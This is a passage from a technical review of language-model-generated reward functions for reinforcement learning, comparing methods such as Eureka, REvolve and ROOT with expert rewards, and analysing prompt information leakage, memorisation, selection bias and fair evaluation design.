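| REvolve, hand-written measure | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
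| Eureka, guided by people | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, hand-written measure | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Replacing the hand-written measure with human judgement added 80 points on average, which corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons. Replacing Eureka's search with REvolve's added 76 points. The source of judgement mattered about as much as the search method, though researchers have put far more effort into search.

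The people-guided versions also scored higher on the hand-written measures, which the other versions had optimised directly. Their advantage was therefore not limited to the contest of human preferences, where a search guided by such preferences would be expected to do well. The most likely reason is the ticked comments, which gave GPT-4 much more information than a single number. The study therefore doesn't isolate the value of the preferences themselves, and it ran each search with only two random seeds.

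Ten evaluators each judged 20 pairs per generation, for a total of 1,400 comparisons over seven generations. The researchers also selected which simulator variables GPT-4 could use and gave them unusual names so that it could not just recall a published reward. The checkboxes also reflect human knowledge, since someone had to decide in advance which aspects of the driving to include.

### Racing against an expert's reward

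*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses models for most of the comparisons and a person for comments. Its benchmark is GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent whose reward reinforcement-learning experts and game designers refined over time. The task description was deliberately vague: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

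In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten rewards and the system trains agents on five of them. GPT-4.1 then describes each pair of agents side by side, using up to three minutes of each agent's driving in 15-second clips, with game data for every frame. A language model reads all the descriptions of a pair and picks the better agent. Comparing descriptions of the same stretch of time works even if some details are wrong, because the model only has to pick the better agent. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the ten pairwise choices into a ranking, and a researcher watches the top-ranked agent and writes comments for the next round.

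To choose five of the ten rewards for training, the system tests them on choices from earlier rounds. If a reward agrees with P of N stored choices, its score is

σ = (2P − N) / N

so agreeing with 15 out of 20 gives 0.5, and agreeing with half gives 0. The idea resembles CARD's check on stored runs. It probably contributed nothing here, however. Michel Ma and colleagues found that the score predicted which agents would do better only after about 100 choices, and the last round had 30 to draw on.

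Ten runs of the full search each produced a final agent, which raced from last place against 19 cars driven by the game. An agent counted as finishing last if it spent more time off the track or in contact with other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. All ten agents stayed within these limits, and three finished higher than GT Sophy on average. The best one ended its races an average of 243 m behind the leading car, compared with 318 m for GT Sophy and 549 m for a human expert.

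Two other versions show what the person contributed. With one reward per round and human comments, eight of ten agents kept within the limits and one beat GT Sophy. With the full search but comments from a language model, only three kept within the limits, and again one beat GT Sophy. Models alone could therefore sometimes find a fast agent, but a few human comments made agents much more likely to keep within the limits. The human comments came from one of the researchers, and a casual player's might be less useful.

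The generated rewards also indicate what the text alone can supply. All 200 rewarded progress and penalised collisions and leaving the track, and 91% encouraged smooth driving. When the researchers adjusted only the weights, the average reward matched the best one almost perfectly on recorded driving. The vague sentence was evidently enough for GPT-4o to find the right components, and the missing information was mostly how much each should count. Adjusting the weights didn't always fix the resulting agent, though. In one of two retraining tests, the agent finished higher but had more collisions than the reward it was imitating would suggest.

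The prompts contained some human knowledge. They gave GPT-4o a list of the game's variables instead of its code, and the researchers acknowledge that they put effort into naming and commenting the variables properly. The prompts also included the game designers' rule that a car is out of bounds when any of its four tyres leaves the racing area, which the phrase "standard motorsport racing rules" does not specify.

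### Particular ways of moving

Users sometimes care about how a robot moves as much as what it achieves, as when they ask a robot dog to trot instead of just moving forward. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) tested *ROOT* on seven such requests, including a trot, a canter and a crab-like sideways crawl. ROOT stores every attempt in a tree, with its reward, policy, a video model's description of the movement and the lesson drawn. One language model proposes a revision, another criticises it in light of past attempts, and a third decides which earlier reward to revise and how. At the end, ROOT picks the policy whose description best matches the request.

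A separate panel of three VLMs gave ROOT's policies an average of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the strongest of five baselines. The researchers also measured the gaits from foot contacts and other simulator data, with more mixed results. ROOT scored 86.8% on the trot against 79.6% for Eureka, the best baseline, and was about level with the best baseline on the pace and the canter. It scored 47.7% on the crab crawl against 65.2% for Text2Reward, and 35.5% on a spider-like creep against 54.4% for LAPP, a method that learns from a language model's preferences. In a human survey on the canter, crab and spider tasks, participants preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons. This lead is modest given that the researchers pooled all the baselines, including some that had barely learned the gait.

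The panel's scores can be badly wrong. Even with three camera views and facts from the simulator, the VLMs gave LAPP's trot 3.94 out of 5, while its measured gait score was 0.0%. The trot measure multiplies survival, speed, coordination and smoothness, so a failure in any of them could produce the zero. Sadikoglu and colleagues warn that VLM scores alone cannot establish correct coordination.

Removing the search history from ROOT cut the average measured score on three tasks from 51% to 11%, and removing the video feedback as well cut it to 2%. The researchers did not try removing only the video feedback, so its value to the complete system is unknown.

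Much of the human knowledge in ROOT is in the task descriptions. The trot description explains that diagonally opposite legs move together and lists the pairs, and the canter description gives the order in which the feet land. A user who typed only "trot" would be relying on the model to supply such details. The researchers also provided the joint names and chose the camera angles.

### Choosing a judge

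When the description names a quantity that the simulator reports, such as speed or distance from a target, a model can write the success measure. A programmer could also write it in a few minutes, and doing so made the search much more reliable for the ant and the quadcopter. Model-written measures are therefore most useful for someone who has many tasks to set up or can't program. The user should still check the measure, especially its tolerances, before the search starts.

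Code is also better for judging fine distances and timing, such as the last few millimetres of a charger's path or the order of a robot dog's footfalls. A VLM is more useful for catching mistakes that are obvious from watching the run but that nobody thought to measure, such as throwing the package or pushing it with the chest. The VLM should get numerical data along with the images. In Gran Turismo, the model's choices matched people's 74% of the time when it had both, but only 63% with video alone.

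People's opinions are the only standard for good sportsmanship and comfortable driving, so people have to be involved at some point. The Gran Turismo system needs far less of their time than REvolve does, because the models make all the comparisons and one person comments on one agent per round. However, that person never sees the agents the models rejected.

There is little reason to give up a coded success measure that already exists. In BIRD, the simple recipe ranked higher with a coded score than with a VLM's ratings. RDA's results on HumanoidBench suggest using both, for example by discarding candidates that rarely pass the coded check and letting the VLM choose among the rest.

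## Comparing with an expert who had different information

Studies that compare generated rewards with expert ones normally remove the expert's reward code from the prompt. This stops the model from copying the answer, but the model and the expert still work from different information. The rest of the simulator's code may help the model by including quantities that someone computed specifically for the expert reward. The same prompt may also leave out a contact force or a tolerance that the expert reward depends on, which puts the model at a disadvantage.

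### What Eureka's Humanoid prompt gives away

In Humanoid, a standard IsaacGym task, a simulated robot has to run as fast as possible. Ma and colleagues reproduce the observation code from Eureka's prompt for this task. The expert reward appears in Rofunc, an open-source robot-learning library. Its copy of the task carries the copyright notice of NVIDIA, which developed IsaacGym.

The observation code measures the horizontal distance d between the robot's torso and a far-off target, then computes

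potential = −d / dt

where dt is the length of one simulation step. It also keeps the value from the previous step. The main term of the expert reward is the new potential minus the old one. Suppose the target is 1,000 m away, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, and the robot moves 10 cm toward the target. The potential rises from −50,000 to −49,995. The difference is 5, which is the robot's speed in metres per second.

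The success measure F is almost certainly the same quantity. Ma and colleagues write it as the change in distance from one step to the next, but elsewhere describe it as forward velocity. Their training summaries give values of around 4, which makes sense as a speed but not as the distance moved in one step. So although the prompt omits the reward code, a model can rebuild that code's most important line, and F, with one subtraction.

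The other terms of the expert reward are partly in the prompt too.

| Term in the expert reward | Already in the prompt | Left for the model to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Progress toward the target | `potentials` and `prev_potentials` | One subtraction |
| Bonus for an upright torso, above 0.93 | `up_proj`, which is 1 when upright | Threshold and size |
| Bonus for facing the target, in full above 0.8 | `heading_proj`, which is 1 when facing it | Threshold and size |
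| Cost for joints near their limits, above 0.98 | Joint angles rescaled to their limits | Threshold and size |
| Costs for effort and energy | Actions and joint speeds | Formulas and sizes |
| Bonus of 2 per step for not falling | Nothing | The whole term |
| Penalty for falling below a set height | Torso height | Height and size |

Someone had already decided to measure progress toward a fixed point, ignore vertical movement, divide by the step length, and reduce posture to a single number. These decisions take experience, and the prompt includes the results of all of them. The variable names also help, since a model trained on text about potential-based shaping can infer how to use two numbers called `potentials` and `prev_potentials`.

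The same prompt also omits the torso height that counts as a fall. The shipped reward function ends a run when the torso drops below that height, so removing the function removes the threshold too. The model can still see the torso's height during a run.

The expert and the model also had different objectives. The expert reward penalizes energy use and joint strain, which F does not measure. An engineer who includes such penalties deliberately accepts a slower robot. When Eureka's rewards produce a faster one, part of the gap may arise because Eureka selected its rewards by speed and the engineer did not.

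### Whether the model used these hints

The precomputed potentials seem less important as a hint in the prompt because the Humanoid drafts that Ma and colleagues print do not use them. The drafts instead read the torso's forward velocity directly from the simulator's state. This also shows how hard it would be to hide F in this task, because deleting the potentials would still leave the velocity, which is nearly the same thing.

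A second experiment comes closer to removing the hints. Ma and colleagues ran Eureka on the Humanoid task from OpenAI Gym, which uses a different simulator, MuJoCo. There the prompt describes an array of 376 numbers in a long comment, with no potentials and no ready-made measure of posture. The model had to find the torso's forward velocity by its position in the array. The humanoid reached a speed of 7.68 when trained with Eureka's reward and 5.92 with the official one, so the advantage did not depend on the features that IsaacGym computes. However, the comparison covers only one task, and GPT-4 may well have seen the official reward, because the Gym version had been public for years before the model's training data ended.

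GPT-4 may also have memorized the withheld code during training. Ma and colleagues consider this unlikely for their main benchmarks, which became public around September 2021, GPT-4's knowledge cut-off, or later. Another of their experiments raises some doubt. In it, a person commented in writing on how the humanoid ran, and GPT-4 revised the reward after each comment. The function GPT-4 wrote takes the same 16 inputs as the expert reward, with the same names and in the same order. Twelve of them, including `death_cost` and `joints_at_limit_cost_scale`, appear nowhere in the printed observation code. Either the prompt for this experiment included the first line of the expert's function, or GPT-4 had memorized it, and the paper doesn't specify which. The Humanoid drafts discussed above have much shorter input lists, so this isn't evidence that memorization affected the main results, but it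 does show that deleting a function from the prompt doesn't prove that the model was never exposed to it.

Tasks other than running also include precomputed hints. The cabinet task has a variable for the point on the drawer that the gripper should grasp. The kettle task has one for the position of the spout, which matters mainly for pouring, and the task counts as a success if the spout is within 5 cm of the bucket. A model given these variables doesn't have to work out which part of the object matters.

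### Starting from the expert's reward

If variable names reveal so much of the expert's knowledge, the expert reward itself should reveal more. Ma and colleagues tested this by starting Eureka from the expert reward instead of the usual first batch of drafts. They tidied the reward code, trained a policy with it, and gave it to GPT-4 along with the training summary. The search then continued as normal.

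The comparison used several two-handed tasks on which Eureka's lead over the expert varied. This version did better than both the expert reward and ordinary Eureka on every task. Its first round contained one reward instead of 16, so if the number of rounds stayed the same, it trained fewer policies than ordinary Eureka, and a larger search would not explain its better results.

Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers are good at identifying the relevant variables but less good at combining them. The kettle task fits this well, because GPT-4's revision has exactly the same 13 inputs as the expert reward. One hand has to hold the kettle and the other the bucket, and the expert reward is

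r = 1 + pour − D_right − D_left

Each D is the sum of the distances from five fingertips to the handle they should hold. The pour term is 0.5 − 2x when both sums are below 0.7, and zero otherwise. Here x is the distance in metres from spout to bucket.

In this formula, the pour term is negative when the spout is more than 25 cm from the bucket, so a robot that grips both handles properly receives less reward for pouring than one whose fingers stay just outside the threshold. The training summary is consistent with a policy that kept its fingers just outside the threshold. The left hand's sum was mostly above 0.8, the pour term averaged close to zero, and the success rate never exceeded 1%.

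GPT-4 changed the pour term to 1 − 2x and multiplied it by 5. It also shrank the distance penalties. With the spout 30 cm from the bucket, crossing the threshold had cost 0.1 and now earned 2. Success rose from 11% with the expert reward to 91%. (The 11% is presumably from a separate set of training runs.)

Another baseline shows that access to the right variables isn't enough to produce a good reward. Ma and colleagues rebuilt the template method of Yu and colleagues and gave it an advantage by copying its ready-made terms from the expert rewards where they could. But the method could only add these terms with equal weights, and a policy trained on one of its rewards for the kettle task succeeded 7% of the time.

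A published reward for pushing two blocks supports the other half of the hypothesis, that experts choose variables well. The expert reward uses a separate position for each block and measures each block's distance from its own goal. Eureka's reward uses a single input, `object_pos`, and favors values close to both goals. Unless that input covers both blocks, the reward encourages moving one block toward both goals and ignores the other block.

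The second worked example, in which two hands throw and catch an object, is less clear. The expert reward is exp(−10d − 0.2θ), where d is the object's distance from its target position in metres and θ is its rotation error in radians. GPT-4 changed this to exp(−12.5d − 0.1θ), and success rose from 33% to 64%. GPT-4 said the change would make the reward more sensitive to rotation, but the new formula halves the weight on rotation. F depends only on whether the object is within 3 cm of its target, not on its rotation. So the revision may have worked because it brought the reward closer to F, not because the expert had combined the variables badly. An expert who wanted the object to arrive in the right orientation had a good reason to include rotation.

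The hypothesis is plausible, but this experiment doesn't test it separately from other explanations. Both worked examples start from expert rewards that performed poorly, and each shows the revision with the best F score in its batch. The expert reward also gave GPT-4 a formula, not just a choice of variables. A cleaner experiment would give GPT-4 the expert's variables without the formula. If that helped as much as the full reward, the choice of variables would be the valuable part.

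### What a model cannot reward

Missing variables put the model at a disadvantage that no amount of skill in writing code can remove, at least for a single step. Write x for everything that happens in one step (the state, the action and the next state) and v(x) for the part of it that the model's code can read. Any reward the model writes must have the form

r̂(x) = g(v(x))

for some function g. Now take two steps, x and y, that look identical in the visible variables. Since v(x) = v(y), the reward r̂ is the same for both, whatever g is. If the expert reward differs by Δ between them, r̂ must be wrong by at least Δ/2 on one of the two.

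For example, suppose the cube is fragile and the expert reward is +1 when the gripper holds it with a force of 5 newtons and −1 when it squeezes with 50. If the model can read only positions, the two grips look the same, so its reward must give them the same score. The Assistax tasks in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, in which a robot arm feeds or scratches a person, would pose this problem for a reward writer without force readings, because both the expert reward and the success measure depend on contact force.

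Missing information is a bigger problem when it varies between runs than when it is constant. A tolerance is constant. A model that isn't told whether "at the marker" means within 2 cm or 5 cm can guess, and a graded reward that keeps rising all the way to the marker will work for either. If the model guesses a fixed target's position wrong, feedback from one round of the search can correct the guess in the next. But if the marker is placed at random, at 20 cm in half the runs and 40 cm in the other half, and the reward code cannot read its position, no formula can reward the arm for going to the right place. Training on such a reward won't teach the arm to aim for the marker, even if the policy receives the marker's position as input, so the arm will succeed in about half of its runs at best.

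But the argument only concerns the reward at a single step, while training maximises the return over a whole run. A reward that uses only visible variables may still train an equally good policy.

The hidden quantity may have visible consequences. If a cube squeezed at 50 newtons slips out of the gripper after 20 steps and a gently held one stays up for 80, a reward of 1 per step for a lifted cube totals 20 for the crushing grip and 80 for the gentle one. The policy therefore learns to grip gently, even though the two grips look identical at first.

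A visible quantity may also stand in for the hidden one. Large motor commands usually produce large forces, so a penalty on actions discourages crushing even when the code has no access to force. The penalty fails when small commands produce large forces, as they may when an arm leans its weight on a person's skin.

Alternatively, the expert's extra term may not affect which policy is best. It could be a potential-based shaping term, or it could encourage something that F doesn't measure, such as low energy use by the Humanoid. In that case, a model without the variable can score just as well on the benchmark.

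None of these reasons applies when F depends on the hidden variable but the visible record of the run is the same whatever that variable's value. For example, if a gentle policy and a crushing one produce the same positions throughout, every reward computed only from visible variables gives them the same return, and which one training produces depends on chance.

A search that selects by F can conceal this. If a quarter of training runs end with a gentle grip, the chance that at least one of 16 policies is gentle is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99%, so the search will nearly always appear to succeed. That success is due to the particular policy, because training again on the same reward will produce a gentle grip only a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues guard against this by training five new policies on each final reward and averaging their scores. Someone who only wants a working policy can skip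 this step, but it is necessary for comparing two rewards.

### Ranking by a reward the model cannot read

A search can also gain access to the expert reward through selection. The supervised methods in BIRD never show the model the expert's code, but on MuJoCo, Assistax and HumanoidBench, most of them rank candidates by the return the trained policies earn under the expert reward. On Meta-World, the fourth group of tasks, they use the benchmark's success signal instead.

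Choosing one candidate out of eight conveys at most three bits of information, so five rounds convey at most 15. The model also receives the return as a number, which adds some information, but far less than the text of a reward function would. The ranking can still reveal the effects of variables that the model has no information about. Suppose two rewards for scratching an itch don't use force anywhere in their code, but one penalises sudden movements more strongly, and its policy therefore presses more gently. If the expert reward penalises force, that policy scores higher, so its reward is chosen and the next round builds on it.

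This makes it misleading to describe such a search as working without the expert reward. Comparing ERA-S with ERA-U, the two versions of BIRD's simple recipe, gives the best available measure of how much the access helps, because they differ only in how they rank candidates. Excluding one task on which every method got the maximum score, ERA-S had the highest average of all the methods on nine of the remaining 20 tasks and ERA-U on three, and they tied for the highest on one. Some of that gap would remain if ERA-S used a different reliable score for ranking, because the VLM ratings that ERA-U uses contain errors. On the ten Meta-World tasks, the gap reflects the success signal and not the expert reward.

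One might expect a search guided by the expert reward to end up reproducing it. The BIRD researchers tested whether generated rewards move toward expert rewards over successive rounds, using a measure called EPIC distance. It first adjusts both rewards to cancel out any potential-based shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps, and converts it to a distance:

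D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Rewards that always rise and fall together have a distance of 0, and unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71. The sample was 1,024 steps from policies that already did the task well. The researchers measured this distance for the best reward of each round from four methods, on ten Meta-World and four MuJoCo tasks, with ten searches each.

The generated rewards were fairly similar to the expert ones from the first round, before the model had received any feedback. On Meta-World, the distance from the expert rewards was about 0.2 for Eureka, RDA and CARD (a correlation of 0.92), about 0.3 for the Gran Turismo method, and 0.65 for random rewards. On MuJoCo, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.45 for the four methods and was 0.74 for random rewards. The initial similarity must therefore come from the prompt, from the model's general knowledge of such tasks, or from the presence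 of these public benchmarks in its training data.

Later rounds generally did not bring the rewards closer to the expert ones. On Meta-World, the average distance rose slightly for every method. The distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in ten. On MuJoCo, the average distance rose by 0.06 for Eureka and 0.08 for RDA, stayed level for the Gran Turismo method, and fell by 0.10 for CARD, mainly because CARD's first rewards for two tasks were almost unrelated to the expert ones. In these tests, only Eureka's MuJoCo searches ranked candidates by the expert reward's return, and the rewards they produced still moved away from the expert reward on average.

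Closeness to the expert reward also did not predict which rewards did well. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo, although it reached ±0.4 on individual tasks. One likely reason is that the sampled steps came from a competent policy. Such a policy spends little time hovering over a cube, so a reward that encourages hovering can look almost identical to the expert reward on those steps. The differences that matter most for learning occur in states that a policy visits early in training. The distances also cover a narrow range, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

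Ma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure. They correlated Eureka's rewards with the expert ones over all the steps of a training run and found mostly weak correlations, even though most of Eureka's rewards beat the expert's. One reward for opening a cabinet had a correlation of −0.30 and still scored far higher than the expert reward. These figures are very different from BIRD's 0.92, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Ma and colleagues didn't cancel out shaping, included the early part of training when the policy was still poor, and used rewards written by GPT-4. Both studies suggest that a generated reward doesn't need to resemble the expert's to train a good policy, so a lack of resemblance is poor evidence that the model was missing information.

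### When the description contradicts the success code

An expert who builds a benchmark knows what the task is, but the model has only a sentence describing it, which may be wrong. All four of Eureka's door tasks, not just DoorOpenInward, have descriptions that mean the opposite of their names.

| Task | What the description asks for | Printed success test (handle distance) | The test matches |
|---|---|---|---|
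| DoorCloseInward | Open a closed door | Below 0.5 | The name |
| DoorCloseOutward | Open a closed door | Below 0.5 | The name |
| DoorOpenInward | Close an open door | Above 0.5 | The name |
| DoorOpenOutward | Close an open door | Below 0.5 | The description |

The last row may contain a misprint, because its test is the same as the one for the two closing tasks. Each description also begins with the task's name, so the prompt contains both versions, and a model that writes 16 drafts may produce some of each kind. F then selects the ones that move the door the right way. In a search without F, a VLM that judges rollouts against the sentence will favour the wrong behaviour. BIRD also reports inaccurate task descriptions, so the problem is not isolated to the door tasks.

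Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, try to fix such conflicts before the search begins. They use two instances of GPT-4 in separate conversations. The first reads the user's description, the success code and the environment, then rewrites the description to fit a template covering the robots and objects in the scene, the goal state of each object, the starting conditions, and what may happen after the goal. The second designs the reward from the rewritten description, without seeing the success code. If a task has no success code, the first instance writes some, using another task in the same environment as an example.

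This removes the contradiction, but a description written by a model that has read the success code can include details from that code. If the code requires the handle distance to be below 0.5, the goal state in the rewritten description may well include that limit. The reward writer then has the tolerance, just as LEARN-Opt had the cabinet's threshold from its prose description. A method that works this way should count as having access to the success definition, even though the code stays hidden.

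Heng and colleagues also changed how the search chooses variables. They call the variables a reward uses, together with the operations it applies to them, its reward observation space. For each variable in the environment, their system keeps a table of how many earlier rewards used it and how much success it has contributed. The system divides each reward's success rate equally among its variables, so if a reward with four variables succeeds 60% of the time, each variable gets 0.15. Every prompt includes the table, with encouragement to try variables that have contributed a lot of success or have rarely been used.

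In odd-numbered rounds, the model searches for new variables. In even-numbered rounds, it keeps the best reward's variables and changes the formulas, unless that reward's success rate is below a threshold, in which case it keeps searching for variables. Dividing credit equally among a reward's variables is crude, because an irrelevant variable in a good reward gets as much credit as the one that made it work. Over many rewards, though, the useless variables should also appear in bad ones and end up with less credit.

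On the 20 two-handed tasks that Ma and colleagues used, with the same number of rounds and candidates, the full system beat Eureka on nine, matched it on five and did slightly worse on six. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because a split at least as uneven as nine to six would occur about 61% of the time if the two methods were equally good. Heng and colleagues attribute the six losses to thresholds that were too high, which kept the search stuck on choosing variables. In a partial test, they lowered the threshold to 0.1 and retried two of the tasks. Success rose to 54% on one (Eureka had 50%) and to 100% on the other (Eureka had 96%).

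In tests on four tasks, Heng and colleagues found that rewriting the descriptions gave only a marginal improvement by itself, while adding the table of variables gave a more consistent one. On DoorCloseOutward, adding the table raised success from 37% to 59%. Eureka had reached 96% on the same task without either change, even though the original description asks for the opposite behaviour, presumably because F had already dealt with the contradiction. The gap between Eureka's result and the later ones also suggests that results vary a great deal from one search to the next, so differences of 20 points on a single task should be read cautiously.

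If the table does help, this fits the hypothesis that choosing variables is the model's weaker skill. These tasks have around 400 observed numbers, and the system gives the model a record of which variables have worked. Heng and colleagues left out the nine standard IsaacGym tasks, which have few variables to choose from and on which Eureka already does well.

### A test with matched information

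A fairer comparison would vary what the reward writer knows and keep everything else the same. The design below is derived from the problems described above and is not a published protocol. Its success rates are invented to show how to read the results.

| Reward writer | Information | Invented success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model, text only | The task sentence | 20% |
| Model, text and variables | The sentence and a list of raw quantities, with units | 45% |
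| Model, text and code | The sentence and the simulator's observation code | 72% |
| Limited expert | The same as the model with text and variables | 60% |
| Original expert | Whatever the benchmark's designer knew | 65% |

The usual comparison is between the model with code and the original expert. With these numbers, the model scores 7 points higher, so a paper could truthfully report that generated rewards beat human ones. The other comparisons suggest a different conclusion.

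- Variables minus text only (25 points) measures how much the model gains from knowing what the simulator can report, including any hints in the choice of variables.
- Code minus variables (27 points) measures the value of precomputed features like the Humanoid's potentials, together with other clues in the code.
- Limited expert minus the model with variables (15 points in the expert's favour) measures skill at writing rewards, since both have the same information.
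- Original expert minus limited expert (5 points) measures the value of hidden variables and of everything else the designer knew or had time to try.

In this example, the expert is better at designing rewards, and the model wins overall because of features that a person had already built into the code. Real results could just as easily favour the model. Source code gave no clear benefit in BIRD, which suggests that giving a current model code rather than variables may make little difference on simple arm tasks. Klissarov and colleagues saw the opposite with an older model, GPT-4o, whose reward code nearly always failed without background knowledge of the environment.

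The list of variables needs the most care. It should contain raw quantities such as positions, velocities, orientations and forces, and leave out anything that someone computed for a reward. For the Humanoid, that means including the torso's position and orientation but not `potentials` or `up_proj`. Forward velocity is harder to classify because it is both a raw quantity and F, so a task like this is a weak test of whether a model knows what to reward. Tasks whose success measure combines several variables are more informative.

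In the text-only condition, the model isn't given the simulator's variable names, so its code can't run as written. One solution is to let the model invent names and briefly define each one, then have someone who has never seen the expert reward match them to the simulator's variables. If the simulator lacks a quantity the model has defined, the model must do without it. The person matching the names should not suggest alternatives, since that would give the model a hint.

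The comparison needs several limited experts who have not seen the original reward, each given the same number of attempts as the model. With only one, the choice of expert could easily decide the result, since many of the Hungry-Thirsty rewards that Booth and colleagues collected were unsound.

A separate test is needed to check whether a model is recalling the benchmark's published reward. Researchers can rename the variables and change details such as the target's location or the robot's proportions. These changes should make little difference if the model reasons from its prompt, but are more likely to make it do worse if it relies on memory.

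The treatment of F also has to be the same in every condition, so if the model's search selects rewards by F, the experts should see F too. Running the whole test twice, with and without F, is probably better, because selecting by F can make up for much of what the reward writer doesn't know. An independent reader should compare the task sentence with the success code beforehand to catch mismatches, such as a sentence that asks for a door to be opened when the code checks that it is closed.

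If the expert reward uses a variable that the model lacks, it is useful to add a condition in which the model also gets that variable. If the model's success rate rises to the original expert's, the earlier gap was due to missing information. If it stays the same, either the variable was unnecessary or the model failed to use it effectively, and reading the new reward code should show whether it includes the variable.

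## Matching search effort, training and scoring

A comparison between an expert and a model is unfair if the model gets 400 attempts and the expert gets one, even when both have the same variables. The learning algorithm may also suit one side's reward better, and the scoring formula may exaggerate some wins. Eureka's protocol is a useful example because Ma and colleagues describe it in detail and later studies have built on it. Some of its conditions favour the model and others favour the expert.

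### Four hundred rewards against one

Eureka ran five searches of 80 candidate rewards each, for a total of 400 per task. The expert side had only the reward shipped with the benchmark. This favours the model, but it is hard to tell by how much because the number of versions the expert tried is unknown.

The human experts almost certainly discarded some earlier versions of their rewards. In the PushBlock task, two robot hands push two blocks to separate goals. The expert's code contains three complete formulas for the total reward that are commented out. One adds three exponentials, another adds two, and the last is just the success signal. The formula in use is a plain sum of distance terms. The code also computes an action penalty but never uses it. Ma and colleagues take such leftovers as a sign of trial and error, which is how most designers in Booth and colleagues' poll worked.

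The leftovers don't show how many trials this task took, though, because some of the discarded formulas may come from another task. The author probably adapted the code from one, since the variable that rewards pushing the blocks is named `up_rew` and one comment mentions a "cube in hand", neither of which fits a pushing task.

We also don't know how good the benchmark designers wanted their rewards to be. People who build a benchmark to compare learning algorithms need a reward that lets those algorithms learn something. They have little reason to improve it further, and a reward that let every algorithm succeed would make the benchmark less useful. The expert reward for pouring from a kettle succeeded 11% of the time, and an engineer who needed a robot to pour water would very likely have kept improving it. Ma and colleagues treat the shipped rewards as expert-level work because active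 researchers wrote them, but an expert can write a reward that is only good enough for its purpose. Field and colleagues chose a stronger baseline for their touch-sensing hand, a carefully tuned reward from the best published system for the task. They still compared that single human reward with 100 generated rewards for each combination of model and prompt.

Whether it is unfair to compare 400 attempts with one depends on the claim. If the claim is that a company can save engineers' time, the comparison should match cost, and 400 automatic training runs may well be cheaper than a week of an engineer's work. Both sides need the same number of attempts if the claim is that models design rewards better than people do.

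One way to separate the two is to run a search on the shipped reward as well. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) did this with a simulated humanoid that has to travel as far as possible. The study used two common learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and an optimiser that contains no language model. The optimiser could adjust the three weights in the shipped reward (for moving forward, not falling and using little force), the learning settings, or both. With SAC, it could also rescale the whole reward. The table gives the median distance scores.

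| What the optimiser could change | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,196 | 3,273 |
| Reward weights | 4,464 | 5,284 |
| Learning settings | 4,826 | 4,881 |
| Both | 5,433 | 6,033 |

Searching over the weights of a human-engineered reward, without changing its structure, raised the score by 61% with SAC and 6% with PPO. The SAC search was allowed 80 full trainings, the same number as one Eureka search. A human-engineered reward can therefore improve a lot with search, although the same kind of search did not help a four-legged robot trained with PPO.

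Eureka does not compare its rewards with expert rewards whose weights were tuned over 400 training runs. If its rewards also beat those, the number of attempts could not explain the win. The advantage would have to come from something the language model adds, such as new terms or a better structure.

### Choosing and reporting by the same measure

Eureka picks candidates by F, the same measure that the study reports, so some of a winner's score is luck. Suppose every reward is equally good and trains policies that succeed 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between training runs. If the results are normally distributed, the best of the 16 rewards in a round would score about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean on average, for an apparent success rate of 68%. The best of 80 would appear to succeed about 74% of the time, and the best of 400 about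 80%.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running experiments, calls this maximisation bias and points out that researchers can raise their reported score just by testing more settings. The expert reward's score doesn't rise this way because there is only one expert reward to choose from.

The bias is large with the number of runs researchers normally use, and Eureka runs each candidate only once. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured the bias for one algorithm on a set of small control problems, using 250 runs per setting to estimate true performance. With ten or fewer runs per setting, choosing the best setting separately for each problem overstated performance several times more than choosing one setting for all of them.

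Ma and colleagues remove much of the bias by training five new policies on each final reward. In the example, the winner's score falls back to about 50%, give or take 4.5 points. The new runs need new random seeds, because a setting can fit the seeds used to choose it. For this reason, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, recommend using separate seeds for tuning and testing.

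In a real search, the rewards differ in quality, and those differences persist after retraining. Suppose the rewards' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points and training luck adds another 10. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, and the best of 16 appears to be 25 points above average. Half of that lead is luck, so after retraining it falls to about 12.5 points. The remaining gain comes from having 16 drafts to choose from, so an expert who wrote 16 equally varied drafts and kept the best would gain about as much.

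Retraining also leaves some luck in the result if researchers use the new scores to choose again. Ma and colleagues report the best of their five searches in nearly all their experiments. If someone retrains all five final rewards and picks the highest average, that average is about 5 points too high in the example with equally good rewards. Picking the best search by its original score and retraining only that reward avoids this bias. Both approaches show what 400 trainings can achieve, so a user who can run only one search of 80 should expect a lower score.

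The confidence intervals have a similar limit. For the 20 two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues calculate them from 100 training runs, five for each task's final reward. The intervals reflect how much results vary when the same reward trains another policy, but not how much they would vary if the whole search ran again. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns that leaving out this second source of variation makes researchers overconfident. It adds that such a procedure also tends to underestimate the best achievable performance, which works against the model, because a mediocre setting can beat a better one by luck during the search.

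Ma and colleagues also measure F at ten points during each training run and keep the highest value. They do this for both the generated and the expert reward, which favours whichever has the more erratic training. The best of ten independent measurements lies about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. If success has a standard deviation of 6 points with the generated reward and 3 points with the expert's, taking the maximum adds about 9 points to the first score and 5 to the second. Real measurements drift upward and depend on one another, so the effect is probably smaller. On the two-handed tasks, training with Eureka's rewards was less smooth on average. Choosing the saved policy with the highest return under the reward it was trained on, as in BIRD's simple recipe, avoids using F for this choice.

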